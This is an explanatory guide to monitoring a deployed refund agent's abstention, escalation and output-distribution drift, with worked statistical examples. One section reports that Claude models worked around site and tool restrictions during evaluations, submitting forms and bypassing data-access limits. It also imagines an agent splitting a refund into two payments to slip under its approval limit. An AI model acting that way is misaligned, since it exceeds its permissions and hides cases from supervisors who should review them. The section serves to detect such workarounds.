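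Instructions to be careful can also make an agent abstain too often. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain without evidence stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they shouldn't, but they also abstained on 10% of the questions they could have answered. If the refund agent did the same on its 8,500 completed requests, it would abstain 850 more times and its abstention rate would rise from 6% to 14.5%. The test had only 50 questions and the models are old, so the 10% figure is a rough guide at best. A rise after a stricter instruction can also be an improvement if the agent used to guess in those cases.

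The other causes in the table make a jump in the abstention rate a less reliable sign of a new kind of request. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new kind of request arrives in 5 of 100 weeks. The abstention rate jumps in 3 of those 5 weeks and, for other reasons, in 19 of the other 95. Only 3 of the 22 jumps (14%) then come with a new kind of request. A jump is worth investigating because it raises the probability of a new kind of request from 5% to 14%, but some other cause is still far more likely. A week without a jump lowers the probability to 2.6%, because 2 of the 78 weeks without one contain a new kind of request that the agent handled without stopping. The shop can replace these figures with its own if it records the cause of every jump it investigates.

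### Three weeks at 8%

Three different weeks can look identical on a dashboard that shows only the total. In one, the shop runs a promotion on marketplace goods. In another, it moves its order database to a new system. In the third, it introduces instalments, and this time the agent abstains in 55% of the cases involving them.

| Week | Standard orders | Marketplace orders | Instalment orders | Abstentions |
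|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9,000 at 5% | 1,000 at 15% | None | 450 + 150 = 600 |
| Promotion | 7,000 at 5% | 3,000 at 15% | None | 350 + 450 = 800 |
| Migration | 9,000 at 7% | 1,000 at 17% | None | 630 + 170 = 800 |
| Instalments | 8,600 at 5% | 1,000 at 15% | 400 at 55% | 430 + 150 + 220 = 800 |

An extra 200 abstentions in 10,000 requests is too many to explain by chance, though smaller changes need control limits to distinguish them from normal variation. But only the instalment week fits the claim that a rise indicates unfamiliar inputs. In the promotion week, the agent behaves exactly as before, and the shop needs more staff or better information about sellers' terms. In the migration week, something has changed for every kind of order.

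A formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 splits a change in an overall rate into a part due to the mix and a part due to changes within groups. Let $w_{0g}$ and $w_{1g}$ be the share of requests in group $g$ in the baseline and the current week, and let $r_{0g}$ and $r_{1g}$ be the group's abstention rates. Then the change in the total rate $R$ is

$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{\sum_g (w_{1g}-w_{0g})\,\frac{r_{0g}+r_{1g}}{2}}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{w_{0g}+w_{1g}}{2}\,(r_{1g}-r_{0g})}_{\text{within groups}}$$

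In the promotion week, standard orders fall from 90% to 70% of requests and marketplace orders rise from 10% to 30%. The mix part is

$$-0.20 \times 5\% + 0.20 \times 15\% = 2 \text{ points}$$

and the part within groups is zero. In the migration week the shares don't change, so the mix part is zero and the other part is

$$0.90 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 2 = 2 \text{ points}$$

In real weeks, the mix of orders and the rates within the groups usually both change. If marketplace orders rose to 2,000 while the two rates rose to 6% and 16%, the overall rate would again be 8%, and the formula would attribute one percentage point to the mix and one to changes within the groups.

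The instalment week is awkward because instalment orders have no baseline rate to put into the formula. The shop can report them on a separate line. They make up 4% of requests and took the place of standard orders, which abstain at 5%, so they add

$$0.04 \times (55\% - 5\%) = 2 \text{ points}$$

This works only if the shop already counts instalment orders separately. If its software files them under standard orders, that group has 9,000 requests and 650 abstentions, a rate of 7.2%. The formula then attributes the whole rise to worse behaviour on standard orders, and the week looks much like the migration week. The split depends on how requests are grouped, and nobody will have made a group for a kind of request they didn't expect.

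A problem that affects a small group of requests is also hard to see in the overall rate. If only 100 instalment requests had arrived, they would have raised the overall rate by half a percentage point, which is easy to overlook even though the agent was failing on most of them.

### Finding the cause

It makes sense to check first whether the definition of an abstention, the log format or the grader has changed, because this takes little effort and can explain the rise. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a grader's labels can drift when its model, its reading of the instructions or the mix of cases changes. Labels from fixed rules can also drift when a policy or log format changes. Running the current grader on a few hundred baseline traces shows whether it still gives them the same labels.

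The shop then lists every release and edit near the date of the rise, including changes to the model, the instructions, the tools, the refund policy and the website. Hourly counts help because a jump at 14:05 fits a release at 14:00 better than a slow change in customers' habits. Timing can still mislead if a marketing campaign began the same afternoon. If the old version is still available, the shop can send a random half of new requests to it. Both versions then get the same kinds of customers, so a difference between their rates must come from the release or from chance.

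If counting and releases don't explain the rise, the next step is to split the rate by kind of request and by reason code, which can rule out some causes. In the migration week, abstentions rose by two points on both standard and marketplace orders. A fault in the lookup of sellers' terms can't fully explain that, because standard orders don't use it. A tool that serves both kinds, such as the order lookup, is a more likely cause.

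Reason codes need checking against the tool records because the model chooses which code to give. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had picked "Unknown", the models said the question was at fault in at least 94.6% of cases, even though they could answer most of those questions once that option was removed. An agent could similarly write "information missing" when the order record was complete.

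For escalations the split should go by type as well. tianpan.co distinguishes four:

- policy escalations, where a rule requires a human
- capability escalations, where the agent tried and could not finish with enough confidence
- refusal escalations, where it declined on safety grounds
- abandon escalations, where the customer gave up and found a human through another channel

Only capability escalations are direct evidence of what the agent can't do. The essay adds that policy escalations should stay flat from release to release and that a trend in them indicates a routing bug. That is often true, but an increase in order prices can also cause a trend.

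Replaying a fixed set of old requests separates changes in the agent from changes in what customers send. The shop learns more by replaying them twice, first with the tool results saved in the original traces and then with a test copy of the current tools. If abstentions rise even with the saved results, the model, its instructions or the policy has changed. If they rise only with the current tools, the fault is in a tool or its data. If they rise in neither replay, the new requests are the likely cause. Saved results don't cover tool calls that the agent didn't make the first time, which limits the method in practice. Each replay also needs several runs to allow for noise.

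Clustering can help find kinds of request that have no label yet. Software can convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then look for dense groups. It can also group traces by the point of failure, such as the tool that returned nothing or the last step before the agent gave up. tianpan.co describes tools that reduce 40 separate failures to one issue, with a count and a typical trace. The shop should compare the clusters with those of the baseline week, because a large cluster may be an old problem. It should also check for hostile traffic, since a cluster of nearly identical messages from five accounts needs a different response from the same number of messages from 200 ordinary customers.

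The checks give a different pattern in each of the three weeks:

| Check | Promotion | Migration | Instalments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and edits | None to the agent | New order database | New payment method on the website |
| Rate by known kind | No change | Up 2 points for both | Standard orders appear to rise to 7.2% |
| Replay with saved tool results | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Replay with current tools | 6% | 8% | 6% |
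| New cluster of abstentions | None | Failed order lookups | 220 requests that mention instalments |

The agent abstained on 220 of the 400 instalment requests. If it completed the other 180, some of those refunds may be wrong, and clustering only the abstained requests would miss these errors, which cost the shop more than abstentions do. The shop should therefore search all of the week's traces for requests similar to the new cluster and have people label a sample of both the abstained and the completed ones.

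Suppose reviewers check 50 of the 220 abstentions and find that 45 were justified, then check 50 of the 180 completed requests and find 15 wrong refunds. That suggests about 54 wrong refunds among all 180, though the sample is small and the true number could be anywhere from about 35 to 80. At $50 each, 54 wrong refunds cost $2,700, compared with $1,000 for the 200 extra abstentions at $5 each. The shop found the right requests to investigate because abstentions rose, but most of the loss came from those the agent completed.

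Software can reduce the amount of human labelling needed but can't safely replace it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitoring without human labels depends on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to verify. Its method applies PPI++, which combines an automated grader's labels with a small human-labelled sample, to repeated monitoring. Suppose the grader finds errors in 3% of the refund agent's completed requests. If people find errors in 5% of a sample where the grader finds 3.5%, the grader's rate is 1.5 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 4.5%. Because the human labels correct the grader's, the method limits false alarms however poor the grader is. However, it treats the human labels as correct, and the shop's reviewers will miss some errors.

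### Agents that go on when they should stop

All of these checks start from requests on which the agent stopped, so they miss requests on which it should have stopped but didn't. In October 2026, Anthropic reported cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The actions included submitting forms it shouldn't have and getting past limits on access to data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact".

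A run like this is not counted as an escalation. The agent works around an obstacle that should have sent the task to a human, and the log may show an ordinary completed task. Similarly, if the refund agent may pay up to $100 without approval, it could give a customer who is owed $120 two refunds of $60. Each refund would pass the check, the customer would be satisfied, and no supervisor would see the case. The escalation rate would then be slightly lower than it should be.

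Training may encourage the habit. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around tool restrictions. A model trained in such an environment might escalate less than its predecessor because it works around restrictions instead. The published accounts don't give a rate, and the cases come from evaluations and internal work, so they don't show how often a customer-service agent would do the same. They do show that even the developer can take a long time to notice. One model sent an invented tip to a police website on 18 July, and according to the police, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September.

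The shop can look for workarounds by comparing escalations with the number of requests that should have caused one. In the baseline week, all 240 refunds above the agent's limit went to a supervisor. If the order records for a later week contain 240 such cases but supervisors received only 180, the other 60 need an explanation. The shop can also list completed requests whose traces show that a control refused an action or a tool failed. Many will be harmless, such as a lookup that worked on the second attempt, but the list would also include split payments. Neither check relies on the agent to report obstacles.

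### What a falling rate can mean

A falling rate can reflect a real improvement, such as a repaired lookup or clearer terms from the shop's sellers. It gets less scrutiny than a rising rate because it looks like success, but most causes of a rise also work in reverse. If marketplace orders drop from 1,000 to 500 and standard orders make up the difference, the abstention rate falls to 5.5% with no improvement in the agent. A new model may guess where the old one abstained, or a grader may fail to recognise a new way of saying "I can't tell". If a logging fault leaves reason codes blank and the software counts blanks as completed, the rate falls on the day the fault begins.

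Fewer escalations can also mean that customers have given up on the agent. Some may leave the chat and phone or email the shop instead, which tianpan.co calls an abandon escalation. The shop can find these cases only if it links chat records to phone calls and emails, for instance by order number. Customers who give up altogether leave no later record to link.

The overall error rate is slow to show whether a fall in abstentions is a real improvement. Suppose abstentions drop from 600 to 400, and the agent completes the extra 200 requests but gets 40% of them wrong. That adds 80 wrong refunds among 8,700 completed requests, which raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. An audit of 500 completed requests would include four or five of these errors on average, and the shop could easily attribute them to chance. The shop would learn more by replaying the baseline week's 600 abstained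 requests through the current agent, with payments disabled, and checking every one the agent now completes, since those are the requests on which its behaviour has changed.

The same caution applies when the shop tries to lower the rate. tianpan.co recommends turning escalated traces into new test cases, making a targeted fix and watching the rate for that kind of request the next month. The essay counts a fall as a real gain in capability. Suppose the shop adds a paragraph on instalments to the agent's instructions, and the abstention rate on those orders drops from 55% to 8%. With 400 such requests a week, the agent now completes 368 instead of 180. If it still gets 30% of them wrong, wrong refunds rise from 54 to about 110. The shop saves $940 on abstentions but loses another $2,800 on refunds.

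## How to detect a change in the distribution of outputs

After the shop added a paragraph on instalments to the agent's instructions, wrong refunds rose, but the abstention rate fell and so did not reveal the problem. Completed instalment requests doubled, and counting them might have led somebody to check. The number of these requests is part of the agent's output distribution, which is the shares or spread of its outputs.

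### What the shop can track

| Output | Kind of data | One thing that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome shares | Categories | A new model that abstains more |
| Tool-call mix | Categories | A failing tool that the agent calls again and again |
| Tool-call order | Sequences | An agent that pays before it reads the policy |
| Refund amounts | Numbers | Higher prices, or a misplaced decimal point |
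| Reply length | Numbers | A wordier model |
| Steps per task | Whole numbers | A missing record that the agent keeps looking for |
| Topics | Categories that a grader assigns | A product launch |
| Embeddings of messages and replies | Long lists of numbers | A kind of request that has no topic label yet |

The order of calls needs its own measure because an agent that pays before reading the policy makes the same calls as one that reads the policy first. The shop can count pairs of consecutive calls and check whether the share of "payment, then policy lookup" pairs rises.

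Some of these numbers shift quickly when the agent's environment changes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through 7,040 tasks in environments that changed partway. It counted tool rounds, which are turns in which the agent calls one or more tools and gets the results. The average rose from 10.7 rounds on the three tasks before a change to 12.7 on the first task affected by it, though GPT-5.4 showed no rise. By the fourth affected task, the average had fallen to 11.2, so a weekly average could easily hide the rise.

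In the same study, GPT-5.4 looked up records of earlier work 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times, although both made about 13 or 14 calls per task to the current environment. A shop that made this upgrade would see a very different mix of tool calls even if its customers' requests stayed the same.

### Changes in inputs, outputs and correct answers

Three different things can drift. Let $X$ be a customer's request, $\hat{Y}$ the outcome the agent gives it and $Y$ the correct outcome.

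| What changes | Example | Effect on the agent's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, $P(X)$ | A promotion brings more marketplace orders | Abstentions rise although the agent treats each kind of order as before |
| The agent's outputs for the same inputs, $P(\hat{Y}\mid X)$ | A new model abstains more readily | Old requests get new outcomes |
| The correct outcome for the same inputs, $P(Y\mid X)$ | A seller shortens its returns window | None, if the agent still uses the old terms |

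The names for these changes vary. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that does not change $P(Y\mid X)$, and "concept shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A change only in how common each correct answer is, such as more customers being owed a refund, is a "prior probability shift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely cited review, uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. It calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift because the right decision for each input stays the same. A shop buying a tool advertised as detecting concept drift should therefore ask which of these changes it detects.

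The categories also depend on what counts as an input. If the shop treats the seller's terms as part of the request, a new returns window is a change in the inputs, which the shop could detect by comparing the terms each day. If it logs only the customer's message, the new window is a change in the correct answer and doesn't appear in the log.

Most monitoring covers inputs and outputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly websites of monitoring tools. Changes in inputs and in predictions were among the properties monitored most often. Only two sources monitored the relation between inputs and correct outcomes.

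Somebody has to find out the correct outcome before an output can be labeled, so labels often arrive late or never. A corrective action can also prevent a label from being collected. If a supervisor blocks a doubtful refund, for example, the shop may never learn whether the seller would have covered it. Monitoring tools therefore rely on indirect measures such as distances between distributions, scores from LLM graders and response times.

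There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 9 reported tests in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites.

When correct answers are available, two monitors can separate the kinds of drift. *WATCH* (2025) runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another that also uses the correct answers. If both raise an alarm, unusual inputs probably caused the problem. If only the second does, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed. The shop could run a rough version of this with its random audits. A rise in audited errors while the mix of requests stays the same would suggest that a policy, a seller's terms or the agent itself has changed.

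### Five ways to measure a change

The population stability index comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether new applicants still resemble those on whom they built a model. It compares shares across groups. If $q_j$ is the baseline share of group $j$ and $p_j$ its current share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The index is zero when all the shares match. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the customary rule, which treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything above that as a substantial one. The index works for outcomes, topics and tool calls, and for amounts or lengths once the shop has divided them into bands.

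It fails when a group exists in one period but not the other, because the formula then gives infinity. This happens whenever the shop adds a tool. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $m_j = (p_j+q_j)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

A group with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If a new instalment tool takes 4% of all calls and the other tools shrink in proportion, the divergence is 0.02.

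For numbers with a natural order, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic needs no bands. Let $F_0(x)$ be the share of baseline refunds of $x$ dollars or less, and $F_1(x)$ the same share this week. The statistic is the widest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_0(x)|$$

If 60% of baseline refunds were $40 or less but only 52% are this week, and the gap is no wider at any other amount, $D$ is 0.08. The statistic suits refund amounts, reply lengths and durations, but not unordered categories such as tools, because the running totals would depend on the order in which the categories were listed.

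The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can miss rare, expensive errors. Suppose an agent pays 8,000 refunds in each of two otherwise identical weeks, but in the second week a misplaced decimal point turns 80 refunds of $8 into refunds of $80. The shop loses $5,760. Only 1% of the refunds changed, so $D$, the largest gap between the two weeks' cumulative distributions, is 0.01. With samples of this size, the gap would have to be about 0.021 to be significant at the 5% level. A program that compares each refund with the price on the order would find all 80 errors.

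Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so neither bands nor running totals are practical. A kernel test uses a function $k$ that gives a high score to two similar embeddings and a low score to two different ones. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the baseline week and $y$ and $y'$ from the current one, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

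It compares the average similarity between texts from the same week with the average similarity between texts from different weeks. If both weeks' texts come from the same distribution, these averages are equal and the result is zero.

To test whether a result above zero is more than chance, the shop can pool the texts from both weeks, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the result, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original result. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses this kind of permutation test on token probabilities.

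Alternatively, the shop can train a classifier to predict which week a message came from and test it on messages not used in training. With 1,000 test messages from each week, a classifier that learned nothing would be right 50% of the time, give or take about two points. An accuracy of 56% would be clear evidence of a difference. An advantage of this method is that people can find what changed by reading the messages the classifier most confidently assigns to the current week. For example, most of them might mention instalments.

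Both tests respond to any kind of difference in the text, including references to Christmas. They can also miss a small difference that matters. For example, "The seller's terms cover this" and "the seller's terms don't cover this" share most of their words and often have similar embeddings.

### One change, measured several ways

Suppose that in a later week of 10,000 requests, completions fall from 85% to 81%, abstentions rise from 6% to 8% and escalations rise from 9% to 11%. The stability index is

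$$(-0.04)\ln\frac{0.81}{0.85} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.08}{0.06} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.11}{0.09} = 0.0019+0.0058+0.0040 \approx 0.012$$

Under the usual rule, this change is not substantial. If abstentions replaced some completions and nothing else changed, the abstention rate would have to rise from 6% to more than 15% before the index reached 0.1.

A chi-square test gives a very different impression. With $n$ requests and the baseline shares treated as fixed,

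$$\chi^2 = n\sum_j\frac{(p_j-q_j)^2}{q_j} = 10{,}000\left(\frac{0.0016}{0.85}+\frac{0.0004}{0.06}+\frac{0.0004}{0.09}\right) \approx 130$$

With three outcomes, anything above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. The baseline week is also a sample, so a stricter test would allow for chance variation in both weeks. That lowers the result to about 58, still far above the threshold.

The index and the test don't contradict each other. For small changes, the sum in the chi-square formula is close to the stability index (0.013 against 0.012 here), so chi-square is roughly the index multiplied by the number of requests. The index measures how large the change is, and the test measures how hard it would be to explain by chance. The same shares in smaller weeks make the difference clear:

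| Requests in the week | Stability index | Chi-square | Probability of a result this large if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.012 | 1.3 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 13 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 130 | Practically zero |

When a system handles a very large number of cases, almost any change is statistically significant. du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, but few people would call the population unstable. At the refund shop, a rise in abstentions from 6% to 6.5% would be statistically significant in a single week but would cost only $250.

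The stability index can give false alarms when there are few requests, because chance alone can raise it. How much it rises depends on the number of groups and the number of requests. With a fixed baseline, ten equal groups and 100 requests a week, chance pushes the index above 0.1 in more than a third of weeks. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which compared five detectors on census data, also found that the index gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. A shop with few requests should work out its own threshold by simulating weeks from the baseline shares, or wait until it has more data.

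Neither a p-value nor an index measures practical importance. The 200 extra abstentions cost the shop $1,000, and 1,100 escalations are 100 more than its staff can handle in a week, even though the change is negligible by the customary rule.

The 0.1 level comes from credit scoring and has no special meaning for a refund agent. du Pisanie and colleagues say such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. They propose a measure of effect size that doesn't depend on the number of customers, and suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. On the shop's figures, that measure comes to 0.107, so two rules from the same field disagree about the same week. A simpler measure that they recommend is the overlap between the two distributions, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each outcome:

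$$0.81+0.06+0.09 = 96\%$$

A manager can use this without knowing any statistics. The other 4% means that 400 more requests than before ended without a completed answer or action, and the shop can work out what they cost.

The chi-square test also assumes that requests are independent, but one failed database can affect hundreds of requests, and one customer can write three times. The evidence for a change is therefore usually weaker than the p-value indicates. Testing every week also raises the chance of a false alarm.

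### Combining many measures into one score

A single score would be easier to follow than eight separate outputs. *AgentAssay* (2026) condenses each trace into a short list of numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint, that covers features such as the share of calls to each tool. It then uses Hotelling's $T^2$, a statistical test that compares several averages at once, to check whether two versions of an agent differ. The paper argues that an agent's wording changes with every run but its pattern of tool use, depth of reasoning and output structure vary little. This makes the fingerprint sensible to compare after an update, though the shop would still have to find out which feature changed.

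A weighted average can hide the failure of a whole group of indicators. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. The index has 12 components in four groups: consistency of responses (30% of the score), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and limits on behaviour (20%). Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. If every tool-use component fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75 and would not signal drift.

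Rath's results also need care because they come from a simulation. The paper models 847 workflows, generates the labels for correct outputs, and describes its results as projections. In these projections, agents that drift succeed on 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. According to the methods section, the 18-month observation windows are simulated time, although the limitations section makes the study sound like fieldwork by referring to these windows and to data from enterprise applications in financial services. The figures therefore follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

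The list of components is still a useful source of ideas. It includes a chi-square test on how often the agent calls each tool, the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of calls into another, and the spread of values it passes to each tool. The shop could use all three and report them separately.

### When a monitor no longer fits the agent

A monitor that compares an agent with its past behaviour can stop working when the agent gets a new model. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested this on 2,823 runs of real agents. The monitor learns only from healthy runs. After each step, it predicts the next one from the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details such as the tool called and the time taken. It adds up its prediction errors during the run and raises an alarm if the total gets too high.

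Dubey trained the monitor on an agent running Qwen2.5 7B, then moved it to one running Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The results are AUROC scores, which measure the chance that the monitor rates a failed run as more suspicious than a healthy one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor used on the Llama agent | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on healthy Qwen runs | 0.527 |
| Trained on healthy Llama runs | 0.885 |

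Before retraining, the monitor also raised an alarm on 75% of the healthy Llama runs. The Llama agent behaved differently from the agent the monitor was trained on, but it wasn't failing more often.

A well-fitted monitor of this kind still catches some failures much better than others. Across nine sets of runs, it caught 48% to 100% of cases in which an agent repeated itself in a loop, but at most 20% of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. Dubey planted most of these failures. On a small set of failures that arose naturally, the unadjusted monitor ranked failed runs no better than chance, and it caught one of three fabrications.

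Recalculating the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received was simpler than the monitor and worked better. On the same runs, this check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Both checks also worked on the Llama agent without any adjustment, because correct arithmetic doesn't depend on the model. They suit tasks with a total that a program can recompute. For example, they can verify the amount of a refund, but not whether the kettle was really broken.

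Most of the models were small and are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the need to recalibrate. When the shop changes its model, it should build a new baseline for reply length, steps and tool calls from requests with outcomes verified by people or records. Otherwise, if the new model pays 5% of refunds wrongly from its first day, the baseline will include those errors as normal behaviour.

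### Detecting a silent change of model

The shop can recalibrate only if it knows the model has changed, and the provider may not announce a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which queried 189 hosted models every hour, found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. It found none on OpenAI's 19 models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

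In tests on models that the researchers had altered, the method could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. But it requires the provider to reveal token probabilities, and these were available for only 23% of the hosted models that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without the token probabilities. At the lowest randomness setting, a model starts its reply to most prompts with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied and the model switches between them. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that it always starts with the same token. The method searches for such prompts, records how often each token appears, and repeats the prompts at intervals to see whether those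 frequencies have changed.

The researchers tested 53 hosted models for 23 days, collecting three replies a day to each of up to five prompts per model. Eight models showed a lasting change. Together AI's public log confirms one of these changes, recording that the provider redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per model per year. The 53 were mostly cheap models for which the researchers had already found a suitable prompt, so eight in 53 is not an estimate of the share of all hosted models that change.

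Some faults affect only part of the traffic, so a handful of test prompts may miss them. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a similar case, in which a provider saves money by answering some requests with a compressed version of the model. It measures how well several tests detect the substitution as the proportion of those requests grows.

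None of these methods shows whether a change matters to customers, so after a positive result the shop should replay its fixed set of old requests. A negative result doesn't rule out a change in the agent, since the prompts go straight to the model without the shop's instructions, tools or data.

### Harmless changes and harmful stability

An agent's outputs should sometimes change a lot. In December, the shop's customers buy expensive presents, so refund amounts rise and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic rises with them, even if every refund is correct. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing detectors for raising false alarms over such harmless shifts. Zhang and colleagues define a shift as harmful when the error rate rises too far above its level before deployment. Their method corrects an automated grader with a small set of human labels.

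*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tables of data, illustrates the difference between harmless and harmful changes with points on a plane and a line that divides them into two classes. If the points slide along the line, they look unfamiliar but are no harder to classify. If the line rotates, many points change class and the model misclassifies them. The paper made the two changes equally large, so a measure of distance alone could not distinguish them. The paper's detector, which doesn't use the correct answers, raised no alarm for small slides but raised false alarms for large ones.

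The opposite case, a fault that doesn't change the outputs, is more dangerous for the shop because nothing prompts anyone to look. Suppose an outside seller with 200 refunds a week cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14, and a quarter of those refunds fall between the two limits. The agent still has the old terms, so each week it pays 50 refunds, worth $2,500 in total, that the seller won't cover. The outcomes stay at 85%, 6% and 9%. Refund amounts, tool calls and reply lengths don't change either, and every measure in this section stays close to zero. An agent with the new terms would have started to refuse those 50 customers.

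*Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit agent whose approval rate stays at 73% even though the reasons for its decisions have shifted in a way that an attacker could exploit. The paper proposes tracking changes in the agent's written reasoning as well as its decisions. It also warns that written reasoning is only a proxy for the hidden process, so stable written reasoning doesn't prove that the process is correct or unchanged.

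Somebody has to check individual cases to connect a distribution with harm. Naveed and colleagues recommend following up samples of both the cases that a monitor flagged and those it didn't. The shop could audit 100 refunds from the part of the distribution that changed, such as the expensive December orders, and 100 from the rest. Similar error rates would suggest that the change is harmless. If the errors are mainly among the refunds that no monitor flagged, the shop is tracking the wrong outputs.

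## When a change should raise an alarm

The shop can't audit 200 refunds every time a number moves, so it needs a rule that separates ordinary variation from changes worth investigating. Tighter limits catch small changes earlier but also produce more false alarms.

### Choosing a baseline

AWS recommends two to four weeks of data for a first baseline, but the right length depends on the number of requests. With 10,000 requests, a measured abstention rate of 6% is accurate to within about half a percentage point. A shop with 200 requests a week has 800 after four weeks, so if it measures the same 6%, its true rate could be from 4.4% to 7.6%. Hospitals that monitor rare events use much longer baselines. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) used four years of births to set the expected rate of newborns in poor condition for the fifth year,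 with separate charts for first-time mothers and others.

Days of the week can need separate baselines too. Suppose the refund agent gets 1,600 requests on each weekday and abstains on 5.5% of them, and gets 1,000 on each weekend day and abstains on 8%. The overall rate for the week is 6%. If the shop sets daily limits around 6%, more than a third of normal weekend days will raise an alarm, while a weekday rise from 5.5% to 7.5% will usually go unnoticed.

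Seasonal changes are harder to judge because a shop that launched its agent in spring has no previous December to compare with. It can at least adjust for the mix of orders. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on medical imaging, predicts how often an AI tool should report a finding given each patient's age and sex, and monitors the difference between the prediction and the tool's output. For the refund shop's promotion week, the same adjustment would predict exactly the 800 abstentions that occurred, so it would raise no alarm.

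AWS also recommends a rolling baseline, which moves as the agent's normal behaviour changes. This can hide slow deterioration. Suppose the abstention rate climbs by 0.05 percentage points a week, from 6% to 8% over 40 weeks. The average of the previous four weeks is never more than about 0.125 points below the current rate, so no single week looks unusual. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline of 6% would probably raise an alarm within 15 weeks.

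*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates both problems in a simulation of five agents that learned from one another. Ordinary learning caused repeated false alarms with a fixed baseline but not with a rolling one. The researchers then made one agent give a planted reply more and more often, up to 75% of the time. The rolling baseline caught this change when it was spread over 10 steps but mostly missed it over 800, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. The researchers conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between allowing for ordinary learning and catching slow, harmful changes. The shop can reduce the problem by keeping both baselines and by auditing refunds, because an audit compares the agent's decisions with the correct ones rather than with its own past decisions.

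A release creates a similar risk all at once, because an automatic reset would accept a new model's faults as normal. Keeping the old baseline at first would be safer, even though it may raise an alarm. The shop can then audit a random sample of completed requests, along with old requests that get a different outcome when replayed, and adopt the new baseline only if errors are no more common than before. For tools that read tissue samples, *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly recommends an impact assessment after each software or model change and, where warranted, a new validation before the tool returns to use. The shop should also compare each release's error rate with the original one. Otherwise, it could accept four releases that each add half a percentage point, raising the error rate by two points in total.

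### Control limits for a rate

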